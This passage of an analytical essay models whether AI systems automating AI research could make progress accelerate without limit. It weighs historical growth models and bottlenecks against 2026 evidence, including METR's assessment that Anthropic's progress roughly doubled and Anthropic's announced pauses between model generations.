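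| λ | β | r | History with human researchers | Exponent with AI researchers | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | steady 6% a year | 1.2 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | steady 6% a year | 0.8 | 1.15 |

When AI takes over the research, the first technology accelerates and the second slows down. Either outcome could follow a long record of steady growth, such as Karpathy's 2% a year. How much research the growth required is more informative. By Bloom and colleagues' estimates, the US economy as a whole (r of about 0.3) would behave like the second technology, and computer chips (r of about 5) like the first.

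Even the second technology improves faster without people if its computers keep improving. With C growing by 4% a year, A settles into growth of 8% a year, about three times the 2.7% it reached when the human staff grew by 4%. The loop is still too weak to make growth keep accelerating.

Ord notes that, strictly, this is a model of a "labour explosion", since A measures how cheaply AI can work, not how intelligent it is. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. That seems right as long as labour is what limits research. If something else limits it, more labour of any quality will achieve less than the equation predicts.

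### Three changes at once

Taking people out of the loop would change three things, with different effects.

- Researchers become a product of the loop, which raises the growth exponent by λ.
- Researchers can be copied and sped up, which raises the pace of research immediately but leaves the exponent alone.
- The generation time can shrink, because nobody has to raise, train or hire the next researcher.

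Kremer's farmers already had the first of these. Doubling their technology could support eight times as many people, whereas doubling software efficiency supports only twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of technology therefore feeds back less strongly in the AI loop than it did in the human loop before birth rates fell, but the AI loop takes less time.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff wrote in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive, but training the next would cost very little, because the contents of one memory can be copied straight into another. Running AI researchers faster helps more than copying them. If λ is 0.6, a hundred AI researchers working at human speed achieve about 16 times as much as one. Ten researchers who each work ten times as fast use about the same computing but achieve about 40 times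 as much, because they get through ten years of a small team's work in one year. This assumes that the hardware can run a model that fast and that the researchers never have to wait for anything.

The effect on generation time depends on what the researchers improve. Ord discusses a suggestion by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that each AI system could make its successor slightly quicker to train, so that each generation is shorter than the last. None of the three expects this to continue indefinitely.

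### Solomonoff's doublings

Solomonoff worked out what such a loop would do to Moore's law. In the simplest version, which Ord gives, AI systems supply all the labour that keeps computers improving, and computing speed first doubles in two years. The AI researchers then run on computers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computing speed would become infinite.

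The model in the 1985 paper starts more slowly and includes money. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that the halving time would fall to two years once there was as much AI research labour as human. In his model, a fixed yearly budget buys AI researchers, and computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the total number of researchers, human and artificial. If the budget could buy the equivalent of the whole computer science community each year at starting prices, the model reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. A budget a hundred times smaller therefore makes the wait less than five times longer, because most of the growth comes from the loop itself.

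He did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he noted that cheaper computing had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold over the 11 years.

Taken literally, the model assumes that doubling research labour always doubles the rate of progress, so λ is 1 and β is 0. Charles Jones rejected this assumption in 1995, and keeping Moore's law on pace took 18 times as many researchers. But correcting the assumption hardly changes the answer. With the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for chips, the doublings take 2 years, 1.15 years, 0.66 years and so on, which add up to 4.7 years instead of four.

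Physical production is a much bigger obstacle. In the simple version, the fourth doubling takes three months, which is about as long as an advanced chip now spends in the factory. The fifth would take six weeks, about half the time needed to make the chips. Building a factory for a new process takes years. The model could therefore be roughly right about the first doubling or two of computing speed, but it can't be right about the fifth.

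A similar curve appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. As Thorstad describes it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18, about three days later. Thorstad argues that growth this extraordinary requires correspondingly strong evidence, and that it is not enough to show that nothing rules it out. The last three days of Bostrom's curve therefore need stronger evidence than the first year, in which intelligence only has to grow a few times over.

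### Estimates for AI software

In a 2025 paper, Eth and Davidson leave factories out of the analysis by holding the supply of computers fixed. They ask whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating once AI systems can do all the research, a process they call a software intelligence explosion. They argue that the returns to software research could be high enough for this to happen.

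Davidson and Tom Houlden then tried to estimate its speed and size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They put the speed-up when AI first takes over all the research at 2 to 32 times (median 8), and r at 0.4 to 3.6 (median 1.2). They gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

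These ranges allow very different futures. For the next table, I assume that λ is 0.6, that software efficiency doubles every eight months while people do the research, and that full automation makes research eight times faster, so the first doubling after automation takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings in the first year | The same progress at the old rate |
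|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.87 | 3.9 | 2.6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 8 years |
| 1.2 | 0.93 | 23.5 | 16 years |
| 3.6 | 0.74 | no limit after 4 months | not applicable |

In the last two rows, something would have to limit the growth. Even 23.5 doublings is a twelve-million-fold improvement, and software may not have that much room to improve. Davidson and Houlden allow for such a limit, which is one reason their forecast is more modest than the table. In the first row the loop weakens, with each doubling taking nearly twice as long as the last, but the first year still brings 2.6 years of progress. If automation initially made research only twice as fast, that figure would be 1.4 years.

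The numbers for r deserve little confidence. Both papers rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, so they don't count as separate evidence, and those estimates, for image recognition and chess programs, were themselves uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges include values below it, and the measures of research input and output are very imperfect. It argues that settling the matter will probably take experiments rather than more analysis of the same data.

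Correcting one bias would probably help the sceptics' case. While researchers were making these gains, AI companies were also buying far more computers for their experiments, and some of the progress must have come from the extra computing. If we attribute all of it to the researchers, our estimate will be too high for a world in which research labour explodes and the number of computers stays the same.

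### Leaving one task at a time

The most natural objection is that people have been leaving these loops for centuries. Technicians stopped cutting chip masks by hand, and programmers stopped writing machine code. Each time somebody automated a task, people moved to the tasks that remained, and growth continued much as before.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) modelled AI as the latest form of an automation process that is more than 200 years old and includes steam power and electricity. On this view, self-driving cars are a natural next step after autopilots and computer-controlled engines. They note that this assumption has the advantage of letting historical experience inform forecasts, and they also study models that drop it.

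Their explanation for the missing jump starts from an observation by the economist William Baumol. When some activities become much more productive and others don't, the slow ones take up a growing share of spending and hold back overall growth. Televisions and food have become cheap, but they are poor substitutes for healthcare and education, so people spend a larger share of their income on healthcare and education. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites a study by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson, which found that uneven innovation across industries has slowed American productivity growth. Research may likewise be held up by whichever of its steps is essential and hard to improve.

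Aghion and colleagues show that growth can stay constant if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. In a simplified case, every task is essential, machines do their tasks almost for free, and they take over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. The same workers then have 2% fewer tasks to cover, so output grows by about 2%. After a century, people would do only 13% of the original tasks, and growth would still be about 2% a year.

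So the steady record is what we should expect from gradual automation. But growth might not stay steady if the last tasks were automated too. In this example, growth depends on how fast AI takes over people's tasks. If it took over 20% of the remaining tasks each year, output would grow by 25% a year. Once no tasks were left for people, output would no longer depend on how many people there were.

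The next table shows how much progress in research depends on how completely the work is automated. The second and third columns apply Amdahl's law, so the human share of the work takes as long as it did before. The last column assumes that AI and people can partly substitute for each other, so L becomes (C × A)^s × H^(1−s), where s is the AI's share and H is the number of people. The growth exponent is then 1 + λs − β, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4.

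| Share of research that AI does | Speed-up if AI's part is instant | Speed-up if AI's part is 10 times faster | Growth exponent if AI can partly replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 | 1.14 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 | 1.19 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 | 1.2 |

If every remaining human task is indispensable, partial automation can speed up work only by a limited amount, and nearly all the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Going from no automation to 50% doubles the speed, and so does going from 98% to 99%. This helps to explain why centuries of automation felt gradual. It also means a laboratory could automate most of its research and see only a modest acceleration. That would be weak evidence about what happens afterwards.

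If people and AI can partly replace each other, the loop in this example starts to accelerate when AI does two-thirds of the work. In general the threshold is 1/r, which would be 83% with Davidson and Houlden's median for r. If r were below 1, no amount of automation would be enough.

Sceptics can still answer that the last tasks to be automated are left until last because they are the hardest, and that people keep finding new work to do. Both have been true so far. Whether AI can take over every essential part of research depends on its abilities, and the record of earlier tools cannot show whether it will, because none of them did the whole job.

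### A large speed-up without a runaway

A limited speedup can still be large. Suppose AI permanently takes over 90% of the research on the technology that grew by 6% a year with a staff growing by 4%, making the research ten times as fast. People still do the rest, so growth does not accelerate without limit. It jumps to 60% a year and then declines as ideas get harder to find. Over the first ten years the technology improves about 27-fold, which would have taken 55 years at the old rate. Growth eventually returns to 6% a year, but the technology's level is then about 300 times higher than it would otherwise have been.

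Economists have made the same point about whole economies. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Besiroglu, considers the possibility that regulation, or a preference for things made by people, keeps large parts of the economy from being automated. They call this a relatively weak argument against explosive growth, because such bottlenecks still allow "massive transitory gains in output". They judge explosive growth by the end of this century about as likely as not if automation is nearly complete.

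In 1985 Solomonoff illustrated a one-off increase by listing the inventions and discoveries of the previous hundred years, among them relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission power, lasers and computers, and asking readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year. He expected this much progress from a scientific community a hundred times as large. That is probably too much if λ is below 1. Solomonoff thought λ would be well above 1 for machines, because the parts of a large machine can share everything they know, whereas scientists have to talk to each other. Experiments with groups of AI agents have not supported this so far.

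### Experiments, computers and factories

AI systems doing research would still have to test their ideas, and tests use the same computers that the systems run on. METR's Whitfill and Cunningham give several reasons why an acceleration might not last. Research could run short of data, experiments, or the computing needed to train or run models. AI systems might also become much better at AI research without improving equally at anything else. Whitfill and Cunningham do not find the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming, and they consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain step in the process.

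The argument about experiments depends on how easily thinking can replace computing. Suppose researchers and computers contribute equally to progress at first, and AI then multiplies research labour by 1,000 while the computers available for experiments stay the same.

| How well thinking replaces experiments | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | about 500 times |
| Moderately (an elasticity of substitution of 1) | about 32 times |
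| Poorly (an elasticity of 0.5) | just under 2 times |

In the last row, a millionfold increase in labour would do no better. The growth exponent also falls back towards 1 − β, its value with a fixed human staff, because the scarce input no longer grows with A. The loop could then run away only if β were negative, that is, if ideas got easier to find, and in that case a fixed team of people would already have produced accelerating progress.

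In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure which row applies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic estimate, labour and computing could replace each other fairly easily. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed to test ideas on the most advanced models, the two had to increase together. These estimates support opposite conclusions. Even a clear result would have needed a long extrapolation, because no company in the data had anything like a thousandfold surplus of researchers.

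Proponents reply that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a new algorithm trains a model with half the computing, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, so the scarce input grows with A. This works for experiments of a fixed size, but much less well if ideas have to be tested on models close to the largest in existence, because laboratories tend to use efficiency gains to make those models larger.

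Factories matter less to this argument than they did to Solomonoff's. A software loop needs no new chips to begin, so the months it takes to make chips and the years it takes to build a chip factory would limit how far the loop goes more than how fast it starts. Vinding may well be right that hardware and energy would eventually stop it, but the loop could progress very fast before reaching those limits, and his argument does not show how far away they are.

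### Were minds the bottleneck?

Chollet and Vinding make a more fundamental objection, that individual minds never held technology back. If they are right, L = C × A is correct but unimportant, because λ is close to zero.

In the reply MIRI published, Yudkowsky said it makes little difference whether we think of an AI as one agent or a hundred, as long as the whole pursues goals coherently. A large population of AI researchers could then be a civilization of its own.

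He addresses the bottleneck more directly when he guesses that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast, on unchanged computers, might make progress 50 times as fast. That guess is too high if the researchers simply did their present jobs faster. By Amdahl's law, a 50-fold speed-up requires thinking to take up 98% of research time. If a year-long project includes three months of waiting for a training run, faster thinking can speed it up at most fourfold.

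But people in that position would work differently. A three-month training run would feel to them like 250 years, and a one-hour test like six weeks, so they would plan each experiment far more carefully, get more out of the results they already had, and prefer tests that finish in seconds. How much this would recover depends on how well thinking replaces experiments, which is the same unknown as in the table above.

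AI companies compete for leading researchers with salaries in the millions of dollars, although they could spend the money on computers, so they evidently think a little more good thinking is worth a great deal. This is strong evidence against Chollet's claim that thinking is no bottleneck at all. It is weaker evidence about the value of a thousandfold increase, since the value of each additional researcher could fall quickly. But if Yudkowsky's guess is ten times too high, a thousandfold increase would still produce five years of progress every year, without any AI system improving another.

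## AI research as a partly automated loop

AI companies now run many AI agents on their own research, but people still direct them. The companies have begun to publish figures on how much the agents help, and in 2026 an outside group examined one company's records. The figures show whether this loop has so far behaved like the older ones.

### Who does what

| Part of the work | What AI systems do | What people do |
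|---|---|---|
| Code | Write and test much of it | Say what it should do and review it |
| Experiments | Set up runs, watch them and suggest variations | Choose the questions and judge which results matter |
| Data | Write practice problems and grade answers | Decide what the model should learn |
| Training | Find faults and speed up the software | Choose the model's design and size, and when to start the main run |
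| Evaluation | Take the tests and mark many of them | Choose the tests and decide whether to release the model |

People still do at least some of the work in every part of the loop, and one round takes weeks or months. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, roughly one every six weeks.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is a small example of a partly automated loop. People choose a program and write an automatic test for it. Google's Gemini language models then propose changes to the program, the test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

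DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve the software that multiplies large tables of numbers during the training of Gemini itself. AlphaEvolve found a way to divide up the multiplication that made this step 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, or about a day on a three-month run. By Amdahl's law, the step must take up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also improved how Google's data centres assign jobs to machines, which freed 0.7% of the company's computing power.

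These savings are worth a great deal of money to Google, but they create a very weak feedback loop, because a model that finishes training a day early is no better at finding the next saving. In its paper, DeepMind calls the gains moderate and says each cycle takes months. The time saved for engineers may matter more, since AlphaEvolve took days to do a kind of work that had taken experts weeks.

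### Eight times as much code

Anthropic tracks how much code its engineers merge into the company's shared software. The amount per engineer was steady from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when its model Claude started running code instead of just suggesting it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

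Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that, on standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. This is plausible under a simple model in which output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is a third, eight times as much code doubles output, and if it is a half, it multiplies output by 2.8. The model assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code, which Anthropic's warning gives reason to doubt.

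### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far is the report that prompted Ball's essay, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw internal surveys, test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic turned down a few of their requests. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

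The estimate that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

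METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. People still led the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

In informal polls, staff using the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they gave for a previous model a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

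The stronger evidence is mostly secret. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up would help other companies go faster. His full statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. METR's record makes this a little easier, because its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi's newsletter.

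### A line that became steeper

The published part of the case rests on one graph, and the size of the acceleration depends on how one reads it. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the main alternative reading. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If one allows for the jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez considers this the strongest objection she has seen.

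| Reading of the data | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's own estimate, published earlier with a small model | 1.7 |
| Ord's reading | 1.4 |
| METR's estimate when it includes other companies' models | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |

All of these are above 1, but the lowest is close enough to 1 that the choice of method matters. Including other companies' models lowers the figure, probably because Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. METR also says that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

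An index also depends on which tests it includes. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on advanced mathematics. He thinks coding is more important for a feedback loop, so he watches Anthropic's index more closely. But coding tasks are easy to check automatically, so a company can train on similar ones, and its models' scores may rise faster than their usefulness in research.

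Even a true doubling in the rate of progress would not show that the loop is running away. Epoch designed its index so that exponential growth in capability looks like a straight line. Anthropic's line became about twice as steep around October 2025, which means exponential growth at a faster rate. A runaway loop would make the line keep getting steeper. METR thinks the speed-up may still be increasing, but a year of data on a few models is hardly enough to tell whether progress is still accelerating or sped up only once.

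A similar acceleration began in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index started rising about 90% faster that April, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Few people attribute that acceleration to AI doing research. Rodriguez writes that a breakthrough, new data or a hiring spree might have started the 2025 acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. The 2024 acceleration also lasted, which weakens this argument.

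The economist Karthik Tadepalli independently tried to reproduce METR's result with public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but came away convinced.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. It is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

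In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that it had passed that factor, and that METR calculated from one of its indicators that the pace was 1.97 times the old one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

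On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this claim on the models it expects and on its overall pace (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But the announcement adds little evidence to METR's study, because it rests partly on a forecast and came from a company about to sell shares.

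### Tasks finished without help

OpenAI has published the share of its real research tasks that its models finish without a person stepping in. According to Naam, the share was 86% for tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Averaged over January to July 2026, the longest tasks that the models finished 80% of the time were about 15 minutes long, and July was hardly better than the average.

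OpenAI extended its figures in November, and Google published a similar chart for its Gemini Argon model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% length at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the models' tools. Standard tests suggest lengths 33 to 41 times greater. METR's tests measure how long generally skilled programmers take. A specialist may need only a tenth as long for the same task, but that explains at most a tenfold gap.

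Naam concludes that AI is much further from doing research alone than the tests suggest, which seems right about the present. His claim that real ability is growing slowly is less certain. Researchers who trust a better model may give it harder or vaguer tasks of the same length, so its success rate could hold steady even as it improved. Anthropic's figures are also consistent with AI contributing a lot to research with little independence. Its models collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks, and led about a quarter by August under human supervision, but completed none fully on their own.

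These are nearly all cases of what Ball calls weak recursion. They also explain how staff can feel ten times as productive while the company's progress only doubles. A model that fails one short task in seven saves a great deal of time if someone catches the failures.

### How much the researchers must have sped up

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, worked backwards from the doubling to estimate how much help the researchers must be getting. Her argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) has three steps.

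1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must do more than double their pace to double the total. If growth in compute supplied half the old progress, they must improve three times as fast, and if it supplied a third, 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of theirs. Researchers must then work 4 to 9 times as fast.
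3. Faster progress uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about 10.

The result is close to the 12 that employees reported, though neither number is precise. On Cotra's assumptions, a tenfold increase in what researchers can do only doubles the pace of progress. She adds that this pace will not last unless help from AI keeps growing, because ideas keep getting harder to find and the human staff grows no faster than before.

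Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, calls this kind of loop "lossy self-improvement". In his account, AI becomes central to building AI, but every step wastes part of the gain, and adding more agents and computing power wastes more of it. Cotra starts from similar losses but reaches a much more alarming conclusion, because she expects AI's help to grow fast enough to outweigh them.

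### Estimates of the gain

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop by multiplying the elasticities of its steps. Suppose a 10% better model makes research labour 8% more effective, 10% more labour improves algorithms by 5%, and 10% better algorithms improve the next model by 7%. The product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28, so each improvement leads to another about a quarter as large. Progress keeps accelerating on its own only if the product is above 1.

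By Whitfill and Cunningham's estimate of July 2026, the real product was still below 1. In a METR note, they call their estimates a very loose first draft and ask AI companies to publish more of the relevant data.

METR's later figures allow a rough check of the gain. When the gain is below 1, it equals the share of total progress that comes from the loop. If Anthropic now makes progress at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI supplies 0.72 of the 1.9, so the gain is about 0.38.

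| Pace compared with before | Part that AI supplies | Gain | How much stronger the loop must become to sustain itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 5.4 times |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.53 | 1.9 times |

Naam's September 2026 estimate that the loop needs to be five to ten times stronger corresponds to a gain of 0.1 to 0.2. That agrees with the first row but is lower than METR's central estimate. The gain is below 1 in all three rows, as it was for EURISKO and probably for chips.

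The calculation assumes that progress has settled at its new pace, which is doubtful. If the newest models have not yet had time to affect the next ones, the gain is higher than calculated. The gain also rises as people hand more of the work to AI. The estimates describe the loop as it was in 2026, with people still choosing the problems.

### Who pays for the agents

The gain could also look larger than it is because AI research labour grows with computing power as well as with better software. Suppose a company runs its agents on ten times as many chips as last year, with software twice as efficient. Its AI labour has grown 20-fold, but only the doubling came from better AI. The tenfold increase came from extra chips, funded by customers and investors.

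METR's finding about training compute does not remove this problem, because the chips that run agents are a separate and possibly very large expense. In a post quoted in thezvi's newsletter, the forecaster Peter Wildeford guesses that AI companies put about 10,000 times as much computing into using their own models as the public does.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to Naam, but their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. They and METR could both be right. If Anthropic bought far more computing for its agents, METR would count the agents' work as AI's contribution, while an economist would count the extra spending as an input.

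The forecast depends on why AI research has sped up. If the main reason is that companies are buying more agents, research should slow when their budgets stop growing so fast. But if each agent is achieving more with the same chips, the loop can continue without extra money.

### No bottleneck in sight

Many readers of the METR report reached the opposite conclusion to Naam's. METR looked for limits on algorithms, data, and computing for training and experiments, and found none likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months. According to thezvi's newsletter, a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, with AI systems doing the research themselves, less than a year away. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said the report made superintelligence within one or two years seem much more likely to him.

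Sceptics have a good argument from the older loops. Compilers improved programs by a few per cent a year for decades, and that rate never rose. Chips improved at a steady pace only because more and more researchers worked on them. But at Anthropic, the pace of progress roughly doubled within a year, and METR attributes most of that to the AI the loop produced. None of the older tools sped up its own development so quickly, and the precedents sceptics cite gave no reason to expect it.

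The argument is weaker as a forecast. Tungsten carbide made cutting several times faster in a few years and then the gains levelled off, so a sharp rise can be a one-time gain. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times over 11 weeks, and it says it is not confident in its final view. A year is also too short for the slowest obstacles to appear, such as the time needed to build chip factories. A loop with a gain of 0.38 falls short of a runaway even without a bottleneck.

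Human decisions can also change the loop's speed. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next large training run by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every leading laboratory, because AI cannot yet build its own successor but may soon be able to. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it keeps to its dates. If new models arrive every six weeks and each depends on the one before, a 14-day wait lengthens the generation time by a third, and a 90-day wait roughly triples it.
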